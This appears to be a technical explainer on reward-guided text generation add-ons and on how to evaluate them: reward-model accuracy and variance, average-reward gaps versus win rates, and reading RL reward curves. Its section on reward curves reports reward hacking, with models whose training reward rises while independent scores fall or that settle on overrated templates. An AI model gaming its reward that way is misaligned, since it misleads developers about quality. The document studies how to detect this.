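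A year later, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reported a flaw in this remedy. Its example is a dataset with three comparisons. Opening A leads to the best response and two bad ones, while opening B leads to a mediocre one. The mediocre response loses to the best one and beats both bad ones. Responses that start with A therefore win one comparison in three, and the trained model puts A's reward 0.69 below B's. A decoder guided by that score alone picks B and can no longer reach the best response. The result depends on how many bad continuations of A happen to be in the dataset.

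They make a similar objection to Controlled Decoding, which scores a prefix by the average reward of the base model's continuations. Suppose that after prefix A, the base model writes a response with reward 6 half the time and one with reward −6 the other half, and that after prefix B it always writes one with reward 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the value function scores B higher even though only A can lead to the best response.

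Their alternative, FaRMA, scores each prefix by its best possible completion. Searching all completions is impossible, so training requires the score of a prefix to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. The network scores every possible next token in a single pass, so this rule takes little compute to enforce and decoding is faster. Training alternates between enforcing the rule and minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses.

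On Reddit summaries, FaRMA reached an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the earlier prefix-trained model and 1.46 for ARGS. It took 5 minutes to write 100 summaries, while the other two took over half an hour. On HH-RLHF, the scores were 1.80, 1.63 and 1.41. With only 50 responses per method and standard errors near 0.18, the gap between FaRMA and the prefix-trained model could easily be due to chance.

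Whether a prefix should be scored by its best completion depends on the goal. Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix's value should not depend on the base model, which the add-on is meant to improve. But the standard objective penalises distance from the base model, so its ideal steered distribution depends on how likely the base model is to write each completion. In the example with rewards of 6, −6 and 4, the full-response target at β = 1 gives A a weight of about 202 and B a weight of 55, which supports their criticism of Controlled Decoding. If the base model wrote the response worth 6 only once in 1,000 times after A, A's weight would drop to 0.4 and the target would strongly favour B, while FaRMA would still score A at 6 and B at 4.

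### Correct rankings with small gaps

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still steer poorly if its reward gaps are too small. For a prompt with three possible responses whose true quality is 0, 1 and 2, the table shows how three reward models would change the output at β = 1.

| Rewards for the poor, fair and good response | Share poor | Share fair | Share good | Average true quality |
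|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| 0.5, 0, 2 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 1.25 |

The model with rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 ranks every pair correctly but barely changes the distribution. The model in the last row gets one of the three pairs wrong, ranking the poor response above the fair one, yet it improves quality far more.

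Razin and colleagues measure this property as reward variance, the variance of the rewards across a language model's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two random responses. In the example, it is 0.006 for the reward model with small gaps, 0.61 for the accurate one with large gaps, and 0.50 for the one with one error. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by 100, so variances from different reward models are comparable only if the rewards are on a common scale.

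For a decoder, low variance is sometimes easy to fix by raising the reward strength. A tenfold increase would turn the second row of the table into the third. But raising it works only if the gaps are too small by the same factor everywhere. If a reward model separates good text from bad by 0.2 on one prompt and by 5 on another, a single reward strength will either leave the first prompt almost unsteered or push the second to an extreme.

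Low reward variance does more harm when reinforcement learning trains the system. If all the sampled responses earn nearly the same reward, no small change to the weights raises the average reward much, so learning is slow. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time to reach a given improvement is proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes that minimum ten times longer.

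They tested the idea by compressing ArmoRM's reward gaps while preserving its rankings. The compressed model had 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.111, whereas the five trained reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Training with the compressed model improved the language model much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models, even though improvement was measured by ArmoRM's rewards. The uncompressed ArmoRM had a variance of 0.256, and in the first couple of epochs it also improved the language model more slowly than one of the models trained to imitate it.

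After one epoch, the improvement in ArmoRM's reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because the comparison covers only a handful of reward models, including the compressed model, which was built to be both accurate and slow. An average of reward variance and accuracy on both on-policy and UltraFeedback pairs predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. The advantage of high variance was partly temporary, because with longer training the improvement levelled off sooner for the imperfect reward models, and ArmoRM's reward could start to fall.

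These experiments trained whole language models. The results probably extend to Proxy-RLHF and MARA, which use reinforcement learning to train a small controller, but the study didn't test this. Best-of-n is an exception, since Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however small the gaps between the model's scores.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

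Many developers choose a downloaded reward model by its benchmark score. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models, with RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4, on several language models. The one with the lowest score had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in the reward used for training, but ArmoRM's reward did not show a matching rise. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have picked the least accurate of the four. The reward model that did best according to ArmoRM also varied by language model, so one that works well with one base model may not work well with another.

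Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link between accuracy and results more systematically. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect proxies for it. They then optimised the Llama model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. To score a proxy, they divided the increase in the standard's reward from optimising against the proxy by the increase from optimising against the standard itself. If those increases were 1.2 and 2, the proxy scored 0.6.

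The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this result was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Accuracy is therefore useful for discarding bad reward models but less useful for choosing among good ones, since reward models with similar accuracy gave quite different results. Calibration error was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. Calibration may matter more for ARGS, which, unlike best-of-n and PPO, adds rewards to the base model's log-probabilities.

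One finding from Wen and colleagues seems to count against on-policy testing. When they measured accuracy on responses from the Llama model they were about to optimise, the correlation was lower for best-of-n (0.64) and slightly higher for PPO (0.65) than with the original RewardBench responses. They conclude that sampling from that model may be unnecessary.

The Pythia results probably differ from Razin and colleagues' because the two teams made their reward models imperfect in different ways. Reversing labels at random damages a reward model on every kind of text, so almost any test set will expose the damage. The five models in the Pythia experiment differed in which text they had learned from, and testing them on UltraFeedback pairs did not reveal their weakness on the Pythia model's responses. Someone who reuses a public reward model has the same problem. Both studies are limited because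 they used a reward model as the standard of quality and did not ask people to judge the on-policy pairs.

Wen and colleagues give stronger support for matching the prompts. Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with results on maths, while accuracy on other kinds of prompts correlated at 0.34 at most. They found no such pattern under PPO. Collecting more responses per prompt also made accuracy somewhat more predictive, and when the total number of responses was fixed, using fewer prompts with more responses each generally worked better than using more prompts.

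### The test to run before trusting the reward model

A developer can check the reward model by collecting new labels on text from both the base model and the steered system, using prompts like those the system will receive in use. For each prompt, the developer samples two responses with the add-on off and two with it on, at the reward strength planned for release. People then choose the better response in each pair without seeing the rewards or knowing which system wrote the text. The developer calculates how often the reward model gives the higher reward to the response people chose, separately for base-model pairs and steered pairs.

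If the add-on decodes greedily, it produces only one response per prompt. A second response can come from the sampling version of the same decoder or from running the add-on with a slightly different reward strength.

A few hundred pairs from each system are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. With 200 pairs from each and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 3 points for each accuracy and 4.6 points for the difference. A fall from 70% to 55% would be clear, but a fall to 65% could be chance.

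Errors in human labels can make a reward model seem less accurate on steered responses than it is. Steered responses may resemble one another more than base-model responses do, so people may find them harder to compare. Suppose a reward model picks the truly better response 80% of the time on both kinds of text, while people pick it for 75% of base-model pairs and 65% of steered pairs. If their errors are independent, the reward model's measured accuracy falls from 65% to 59%, although it judges both kinds of text equally well. Having several people label each pair reduces the problem, and how often they agree shows how much of it remains.

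If accuracy is 70% on base-model pairs and 52% on steered pairs, and labellers agree about equally often on both, the reward model can still pick out the base model's better responses but does little better than chance on the steered system's. A further rise in average reward at that strength is then poor evidence of better text. The same samples also give the reward variance for each prompt, which shows whether rewards differ enough between responses to guide the add-on.

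Token-level add-ons need an additional check on prefixes. The developer takes two openings of equal length for the same prompt, lets the steered system finish each one several times, and has people compare the finished responses. The guiding reward model passes if it usually gives the higher score to the opening whose completions people prefer. Replacing the human labels with the reward model's scores takes much less work, but it tests only whether the model's prefix scores agree with its scores for complete responses.

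If the reward model fails on steered text, the developer can add the newly labelled pairs to the reward model's training data, similar to the mixed training sets in the Pythia experiment. Those pairs can then no longer be used for testing. The retrained reward model will also steer the base model towards different text, so the next accuracy measurement needs new responses and new labels.

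## Computing average reward and interpreting a difference

Developers measure an add-on's effect by comparing average reward with the add-on switched on and off. A careless set-up can create or hide a difference, and the result is easy to misread because reward has no natural zero.

### Measuring the difference

A fair comparison changes nothing except the add-on:

1. Choose prompts that nobody used to train the reward model or the add-on, or to tune the reward strength.
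2. Generate responses with the add-on off and on, keeping the base model, prompt format, length limit and decoding settings the same.
3. Score every response with the same judging reward model.
4. For each prompt, subtract the reward with the add-on off from the reward with it on.
5. Report the mean of these differences with a confidence interval, and plot the differences themselves.

Both systems need to use the same decoding settings because these settings affect reward even without an add-on. When Khanov and colleagues ran their fine-tuned base model alone, it averaged 5.12 under nucleus sampling and 5.73 under greedy decoding. A developer who compared a greedy add-on with a sampling baseline would wrongly attribute that 0.61 difference to the add-on. If both systems sample, the developer can generate several responses per prompt and average their rewards before subtracting, so that chance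 affects the result less.

The length limit can also favour one system. A limit of 128 tokens cuts some responses off mid-sentence, so the reward model scores incomplete text. An add-on that makes responses longer will have more of them cut off than the baseline, so it helps to report how many responses from each system reach the limit.

Subtracting the two systems' rewards prompt by prompt gives the same mean difference as subtracting their overall averages, but it allows a much smaller standard error. Some prompts get high rewards under both systems and others get low rewards under both, and the subtraction removes this shared variation. For example, if each system's rewards have a standard deviation of 2 over 300 prompts, with a correlation of 0.8 between the systems, treating them as separate samples gives a standard error of 0.16 for the difference. The paired differences have a standard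 deviation of 1.26, which gives a standard error of 1.26/√300 ≈ 0.07. An unpaired comparison would need 1,500 prompts to match that. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes pairing as a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practicable.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean difference. This assumes the mean difference is roughly normally distributed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) accepts that approximation above about 100 prompts, while *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it below a few hundred. The stricter advice is safer for rewards, because a few extreme scores can dominate a small sample.

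The standard error needs a further correction when prompts are related. If 300 prompts are three turns from each of 100 conversations, and differences within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is about 1.4 times the one from the simple formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a clustered standard error for such cases. To compare many decoders on the same prompts, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores, with a shared term for each cluster.

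### Why only the gaps have meaning

The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the level of the rewards, even for a single prompt. Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt. Define a second reward model by

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For a labelled pair on prompt x, its reward gap is

r′(x, preferred) − r′(x, rejected)
= r(x, preferred) + c(x) − r(x, rejected) − c(x)
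= r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)

The loss on the pair is −log σ(gap), so it is the same for both models. The average loss over all pairs is therefore the same too, however much c(x) varies between prompts. Collecting more labels does not help distinguish the models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant.

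For example, two reward models could be identical except that the first scores every answer to a cookery question 4 points higher. Both would fit the preference pairs equally well. Under the first, a system tested mostly on cookery questions would have a higher average than one tested mostly on legal questions, even if their answers were equally good. When both systems answer the same prompts, each c(x) is included in both averages and cancels in the difference.

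An average reward on its own therefore does not measure quality, and its sign does not show whether the responses are good or bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly notes that a single score has no intrinsic meaning as a probability.

### The ARGS result

The best-known result for ARGS is a 19.56% increase in average reward over greedy decoding, to 6.87, which Khanov and colleagues reported in 2024. They used a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, prompts from the HH-RLHF test set and a limit of 128 tokens per response. They chose w = 1.5 and k = 10 based on average reward on validation data rather than the test prompts. The same reward model guided the decoding and scored the responses.

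If average reward rose by 19.56% to reach 6.87, the baseline was 5.75 and the gap was 1.12. In the paper's appendix, the averages are 5.732 for greedy decoding and 6.872 for ARGS, which make the gap 1.14 and the rise 19.9%. The improvement over the best baseline is also listed there as 18%, even though that baseline is greedy decoding. These discrepancies are small. The bigger problem is that the percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which is arbitrary.

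| Constant added to every reward | Greedy decoding | ARGS | Gap | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.73 | 6.87 | 1.14 | 20% |
| −5 | 0.73 | 1.87 | 1.14 | 156% |
| −6 | −0.27 | 0.87 | 1.14 | Meaningless |
| +100 | 105.73 | 106.87 | 1.14 | 1.1% |

All four rows describe the same responses, scored by reward models with identical Bradley–Terry loss. If the baseline is instead the implied 5.75, subtracting 5 from every reward would raise the reported gain to about 150%.

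Percentages can also reverse the order of two results. Without fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B averaged 3.98 under greedy decoding and 5.03 with ARGS. That is a larger percentage gain than the fine-tuned model's, at 26%, but a smaller absolute gain, at 1.05. Fine-tuning alone raised the greedy average by 1.75, more than ARGS added to either model, so the fine-tuned model without ARGS outscored the original model with it.

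Percentage changes in average reward can mislead, most obviously when the averages are negative. In one of Berdoz and colleagues' comparisons on HH-RLHF, greedy decoding averaged −1.89 and their add-on averaged −0.97. The add-on scored higher, but the usual formula gives a change of −49%.

Percentages do the most harm when developers use them to decide whether a higher reward is worth the drawbacks. Khanov and colleagues describe a 6.8% rise in reward on the 2.7-billion-parameter base model OPT as a reasonable trade for taking 1.9 times as long to generate a response. If the reward scale had a different zero point, the same rise could have been 1% or 60%. The difference in reward, ideally with the preference rate it corresponds to, would be a better basis for that decision.

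Khanov and colleagues do not report standard errors for the average rewards, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.14. Even if the per-prompt differences had a standard deviation of 3 and the test used only 300 prompts, the 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.5. It is much less certain that people would notice or welcome the difference.

### From a reward gap to a preference

For a single pair of responses with a reward gap of 1.12, the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of σ(1.12) ≈ 0.75 that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1.14 gives about 0.76. These probabilities assume that the reward model is calibrated on the responses it scores, which is less likely to hold when the same model guides the decoder.

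Even with perfect calibration, it is a mistake to treat the converted average gap as a win rate, as the four sets of differences below show. "Higher reward" is the share of prompts on which the add-on's response scores higher, and "predicted win rate" is the average of σ(gap) over the prompts.

| Differences across prompts | Average gap | Higher reward | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 on every prompt | 1.14 | 100% | 76% |
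| 4.28 on half, −2 on half | 1.14 | 50% | 55% |
| 9.7 on a fifth, −1 on the rest | 1.14 | 20% | 42% |
| −10 on a tenth, 0.5 on the rest | −0.55 | 90% | 56% |

In the third row, a few very large gains outweigh many small losses, so the average gap is as large as in ARGS, but labellers would prefer the baseline more often. In the fourth row, the average falls even though labellers would usually prefer the add-on's response.

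The two measures diverge because σ flattens out at large gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals the log-odds of preference, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a labeller prefers the add-on's response. Raising p from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99.0% to 99.6%. Both changes raise the average gap by about the same amount, but the second has almost no effect on how often the add-on wins.

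Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate should be the central measure. They set two conditions for a score based on preference data. For one prompt and one response from each system, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the evaluated system's response. Across many prompts and responses, it must weight each comparison by how often it would occur. They prove that only win rate meets both conditions, if "win rate" includes the average of any increasing function of the preference probability. The average reward gap qualifies when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because each reward gap then equals the log-odds of preference, which increase with that probability.

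Real preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. If they do so only 65% of the time, no three rewards can fit all the preferences, and the average gap no longer equals the average log-odds. An ordinary win rate does not depend on the model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines it directly from the probability that people prefer one response to another.

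Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct" because developers often observe only comparisons, not a true numerical reward. The choice of measure can also change which add-on looks best. Earlier theoretical work found best-of-n suboptimal for average true reward, but Sriraman and Block prove that, with a well-chosen n, its win rate is close to the best that any method can guarantee by sampling from the base model and scoring the samples.

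Their analysis also gives a reason to distrust claims about average true reward. They construct cases in which a reward model makes very few ranking errors on the base model's responses, yet an add-on that relies on it loses an arbitrarily large amount of average true reward. This can happen because ranking error counts only how often the reward model puts two responses in the wrong order, so a rare mistake can involve a response of enormous value.

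The average gap is still worth reporting because win rate ignores how much better or worse a response is. A system that slightly improves nine answers in ten and makes the tenth dangerous can have a win rate of 90%. The average may reveal the damage, as in the last row of the table. But a large gap does not reliably indicate a serious difference. The training labels record which response people chose, not how much they cared, so the gap measures how consistently they choose it. If nearly everyone prefers an answer with one spelling mistake corrected, the gap between the two versions should be large even though the correction matters little.

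Publishing the distribution of paired differences lets a reader see both effects. A histogram, the median and the share of prompts with a higher reward would distinguish all four cases in the table. It also helps to read the responses at both ends of the distribution, because an extreme score can come from a real improvement or from an error in the reward model. For example, in one of ARGS's published comparisons, a user asks about winter gloves. The ARGS response recommends a material, while greedy decoding only asks a question, but most of the ARGS response is a run of sentences that begin "They are also". Someone who reads the response can weigh the recommendation against the repetition, which isn't possible from a single reward score.

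### ARGS against GPT-4's judgement

Khanov and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare ARGS with other decoding methods on 300 test prompts. GPT-4 saw each pair of responses in random order and rated both from 1 to 10 on qualities including helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and level of detail. Against greedy decoding, ARGS scored at least as high in 64.33% of comparisons, which the paper reports as its win–tie rate.

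That is 193 of the 300 comparisons, so ARGS lost the other 107. The paper does not report how many of the 193 were ties. ARGS won more comparisons than it lost only if fewer than 86 of the 300 (28.7%) were ties. Ties are probably fairly common on a ten-point scale, and they can produce a high win–tie rate without any difference in quality. Two equally good systems that tied 30% of the time and split the rest evenly would each have a win–tie rate of 65%.

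Sriraman and Block count a tie as half a win, so equally good systems each have a win rate of 50% no matter how often they tie. With 60 ties, for example, ARGS would have 133 wins and 107 losses, for a win rate of 54.3%.

The sample of 300 adds more uncertainty. The standard error of the win–tie rate is √(0.6433 × 0.3567 / 300), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 59% to 70%. Because the rate counts ties as successes, an interval entirely above 50% does not show that wins outnumber losses. In the example with 60 ties, wins would lead losses by 26, which is only about 1.7 standard errors above zero, and chance could plausibly produce a lead of that size.

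The comparisons with other decoding methods reveal a larger problem. Contrastive search, the only new method here, penalises tokens that would make the text repetitive.

| Rival to ARGS | Rival's average reward | ARGS's lead in reward | Preference predicted for a pair with that gap | GPT-4 win–tie rate for ARGS | Tie share at which wins equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 1.14 | 76% | 64.33% | 28.7% |
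| Top-k | 5.48 | 1.40 | 80% | 54.33% | 8.7% |
| Contrastive | 5.25 | 1.63 | 84% | 62.00% | 24.0% |
| Nucleus | 5.12 | 1.76 | 85% | 55.33% | 10.7% |

Greedy decoding comes closest to ARGS in the reward model's scores, but it may be the weakest rival in GPT-4's evaluation, since ARGS has its highest win–tie rate against it. Against top-k sampling, a tie rate as low as 9% would mean that ARGS lost more often than it won. The headline comparison with greedy decoding therefore makes ARGS look better than a comparison with ordinary sampling would.

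Unreported ties could explain part of the reversal. ARGS and greedy decoding both pick the top-scoring token every time, so their responses may be similar, and therefore tie, more often. Repetition is another likely cause, because GPT-4 may have penalised repetition that had little effect on the reward model's scores. In one of the published examples, the greedy decoding response includes three questions about how many strings of Christmas lights the user wants to connect. The paper's diversity score, which is higher when a response repeats fewer short sequences of words, is 0.62 for greedy decoding, 0.67 for ARGS and 0.78 for top-k sampling. Top-k sampling also has a slightly higher coherence score than ARGS (0.55 compared with 0.53), which measures how similar in meaning the response is to the prompt.

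Sampling from the ARGS scores instead of taking the top token raised diversity to 0.77 but lowered average reward to 6.56. GPT-4 did not compare this version with the others, so it is unclear whether the gain in diversity justified the lower reward.

In a second experiment, the average reward and GPT-4's judgments differed in the other direction. With OPT models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, ARGS averaged 5.98 and a model fine-tuned with PPO averaged 5.88. A gap of 0.10 corresponds to a predicted preference of only 52%, but ARGS won or tied 72.33% of comparisons with PPO when GPT-4 judged. ARGS would have won more often than it lost unless ties reached about 45%, so the average reward may have understated the difference. But GPT-4's judgments are only a substitute for human preferences.

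### Scores from different reward models

On HH-RLHF prompts, Khanov and colleagues reported an average reward of 6.87 for ARGS, while the two studies by Rashid and colleagues reported −0.97 and 1.41. Because the studies used different reward models, these numbers do not show that ARGS worked well in one study and badly in another. The base models and test samples may also have differed.

Subtracting the baseline's average reward removes the arbitrary zero but not the difference in scale between reward models. Berdoz and colleagues compared their add-on with greedy decoding from a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using two public reward models as judges and the same family of test prompts. The average gap was 5.78 under the first judge and 2.91 under the second, but the add-on's response got the higher score 74% of the time under the first and 99% of the time under the second. The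 add-on had learned from different preference data in the two tests, so the judges' scales only partly explain why the larger gap came with the lower win rate.

Dividing gaps by the standard deviation of the judge's rewards makes them more comparable. To compute this standard deviation, a developer has the same judge score several base-model responses to each prompt, takes the standard deviation within each prompt, and averages over prompts. A gap of 6 is modest if the result is 8, while a gap of 3 is large if it is 1. The calculation must be done within each prompt because variation between prompts includes the arbitrary constants c(x). The share of prompts on which the add-on's response gets the higher reward also avoids the problem of scale, since it doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

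Neither conversion makes two reward models judge responses by the same standard. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reported that reward models with similar accuracy on data like their training data could give very different rewards to the output of a system optimised against one of them. Optimising for one reward model did not reliably raise the score from another, even when both were trained on the same data. A second reward model is therefore useful as a separate check on the gain, but its scores do not belong in the same column as the first model's.

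This matters most when a paper compares its own average reward with one copied from an earlier paper. To make the comparison valid, the developer has to run both systems on the same prompts and score all the responses with the same reward model checkpoint.

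## Reading reward curves while an add-on is trained

Training an add-on with reinforcement learning produces a reward curve long before anyone compares the finished system with the base model. Developers use this curve to decide when to stop training and often publish it as evidence that the add-on works. But the same shape can have several causes, and telling them apart usually requires a second measurement from the same run.

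### What the axes show

The vertical axis may show raw reward or reward minus a KL penalty. Suppose raw reward rises from 2 to 4 during training while the KL divergence from the base model rises from 0 to 15. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of KL, the penalised reward rises only from 2 to 2.5. With a penalty of 0.2, it falls from 2 to 1 for the same responses. Plotting both raw and penalised reward avoids the ambiguity.

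Most training curves average over a new batch of prompts at every step. Because reward levels differ between prompts, a change in the mix can move the curve even if the add-on hasn't changed. Scoring a fixed set of held-out prompts at regular intervals removes this effect and also exposes overfitting to the training prompts. *Learning to Draft* (2026) trains two add-ons for speed, small networks that control how a language model drafts tokens ahead of time. The training reward rose steadily for both networks, but the speed-up on validation prompts improved at first and then declined. The developers kept the checkpoint with the best validation result. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve decoding under a formal grammar. Its training and test curves stay close throughout, which is good evidence against overfitting.

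Smoothing makes a trend easier to see but can hide short failures. The reward curves in *CodeScout* (2026), a study of agents that search through code, are running averages over 16 steps. With that window, a two-step crash in reward from 5 to 1 appears as a dip of only 0.5, and a sudden jump appears as a 16-step ramp.

A single run is also weak evidence of what the next run would do, because reinforcement learning depends on random choices at every stage. In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that picks decoding settings for each prompt, and reported averages over three runs with 95% confidence intervals. With only three runs, such an interval should extend about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, so it can confirm only fairly large differences.

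The horizontal axis of a reward curve can show reward strength instead of training time. Wang and colleagues plot the average reward of ARGS at strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Each point on that curve is a finished system, so a developer who dislikes the results at high strengths can choose a lower one without retraining anything. If reward falls over training steps, however, the add-on itself has become worse, and the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

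### Five shapes and their companion curves

| Shape | Possible causes | Measurements that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Better responses; longer or more formulaic ones; overfitting to training prompts | Held-out reward, response length, repetition, diversity |
| Early plateau | No more to learn; too little exploration; a rule that blocks further change | Entropy, rejection rate, a second run from a different start |
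| Flat line | Updates too small; nearly equal rewards for every response; an add-on that cannot change the output | KL divergence, gradient norm, reward variance, rejection rate |
| Sudden jump | A useful new behaviour; a template that the reward model overrates; a change in the prompts | Length, repetition, separate parts of the reward, responses from before and after |
| Collapse | One oversized update; degenerate text | KL divergence, gradient norm, entropy, length |

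Entropy measures how evenly a controller spreads its probability over its options, and it is zero when the controller always makes the same choice. The rejection rate is the share of proposed tokens that an accept-or-reject controller turns down. The gradient norm measures how strongly the training signal pushes on the weights at each step.

**Steady rise.** *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives an early example of how a rising reward curve can mislead. When the researchers trained whole language models with PPO, the training loss converged and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the responses to be better. By comparing good runs with bad ones, they found three more useful curves: KL divergence, response length and perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well. The collapsed model wrote longer responses with lower perplexity.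 Low perplexity usually suggests fluent text, so that curve alone could have looked reassuring.

Later work found the same problem. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one setting in which a 2-billion-parameter model's training reward rose consistently while its score from an independent evaluator fell. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's rewards came from programs that check answers, so this failure can happen without a learned reward model.

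Response length is easy to log, and a developer can estimate how much of a rise in reward it explains. Suppose reward has risen by 1.0 and responses have grown by 60 words. If, among the base model's own responses to the same prompt, those that are 60 words longer tend to score 0.8 higher, then length could account for most of the gain. Su and colleagues found that longer outputs did not explain the improvement in their experiments.

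Scoring responses one at a time misses some failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes one such failure, mode collapse, in which a model settles on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs. Reward improves, KL divergence levels off as it would in a normal run, and each response looks good when read alone. To detect this, a developer has to sample several responses to each prompt and measure how much they differ.

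**Early plateau.** Zhang and colleagues trained MARA with four values of the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 1.0. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, all four runs levelled off at a reward near 5. Scores from a second model, which rates how unsafe a response is, settled near −10 (negative means safe). The researchers conclude that the result is robust to the penalty. The hundredfold change made surprisingly little difference, possibly because the short list of permitted tokens already limits how far MARA can move from the base model. KL curves for the four runs would test this, since they should nearly coincide if the list is the real limit.

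One quantity can keep improving after another has plateaued. *CodeScout* fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 successful examples until its loss was almost zero. Reinforcement learning from that point still raised the reward steeply for about 20 steps before the reward levelled off.

When a reward curve is flat, the most useful question is whether the system changed at all. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of language models that reuse their layers in a loop, compares two runs. In the successful one, KL divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084 and the gradient norm stayed near 0.6. In the other, KL reached only 0.003 and the gradient norm stayed near 0.1. Four more runs with a very small learning rate left KL near 0.0002 after as many as 421 steps. Those four runs are no evidence about whether the tasks were too hard, because the model had hardly changed. Different software calculates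 KL differently, so a run's KL is best compared with that of a successful run of the same system.

If KL grows and reward stays flat, the add-on is changing the text without raising its score. Low reward variance or noise can cause this. When Su and colleagues trained a network to choose the temperature for each token, training became stable only after they removed prompts with very sparse or noisy rewards and ignored tokens to which the base model already gave a probability above 0.95. At such a token, the choice of temperature barely affects what comes next, but training still reinforces or discourages that choice based on the final result.

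A **sudden jump** in reward can occur when the controller starts using a response format that the reward model overrates for every prompt. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* reports models that converged on such templates regardless of the input. Comparing responses to the same ten prompts from checkpoints before and after the jump will usually reveal a template. If the two sets of responses look alike, the more likely cause is a change in the prompts or the scoring software.

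**Collapse.** *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a collapse in the last of five rounds of training a 30-billion-parameter research agent. One oversized update at step 20 pushed the model far from its reference. The gradient norm then fell from about 0.15 to 0.003, and the model learned nothing useful in the remaining 50 steps. Meanwhile, the KL penalty pulled the model back toward its reference, and the KL loss fell from 0.74 to 0.055. This was the lowest final value of the five rounds, so a reader who compared only final KL losses would have judged the broken run the most stable. The reward was no early warning either, because it had risen from 0.24 to 0.66 by the fourth round, when the agent's scores on outside tests were already collapsing.

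### Proxy-RLHF

Most of these problems appear in one small table from the 2024 Proxy-RLHF experiments. Zhu and colleagues used Alpaca-7B as the base model and trained a two-layer network with about 30 million parameters to accept or reject its tokens. They took prompts from HH-RLHF and removed the safety-related ones, which left 36,000 for training and 1,899 for testing.

In Zhu and colleagues' method, the controller must accept the current candidate if the average probability of the candidates not yet rejected is at or below a threshold, p_t. Suppose five candidates have probabilities of 0.70, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. Their average is 0.20, so at p_t = 0.1 the controller may reject the top candidate. The other four average 0.075, so it must then accept the second. At p_t = 0.01, it can reject its way down to the last candidate. Zhu and colleagues remove most of the unlikely tokens before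 applying the rule because it only works on a short list. Over a full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the average probability is about 0.00003, so the controller could never reject anything at any of the settings tested.

The table gives the average reward on the test prompts after training on increasing amounts of data.

| Training prompts | p_t = 0.1 | p_t = 0.01 | p_t = 0.001 | p_t = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
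| 500 | −10.14 | −7.09 | −3.93 | −3.46 |
| 1,000 | −10.15 | −6.53 | −4.72 | −4.51 |
| 1,500 | −10.12 | −6.96 | −3.70 | −3.28 |
| 2,000 | −9.70 | −7.05 | −4.05 | −4.45 |
| 36,000 | −9.99 | −6.72 | −3.18 | −2.92 |

Each column shows the effect of training, and each row shows the effect of the restriction, p_t. Loosening p_t from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the final reward by 7.07, while increasing the number of training prompts from 500 to 36,000 raises the reward by at most 0.75.

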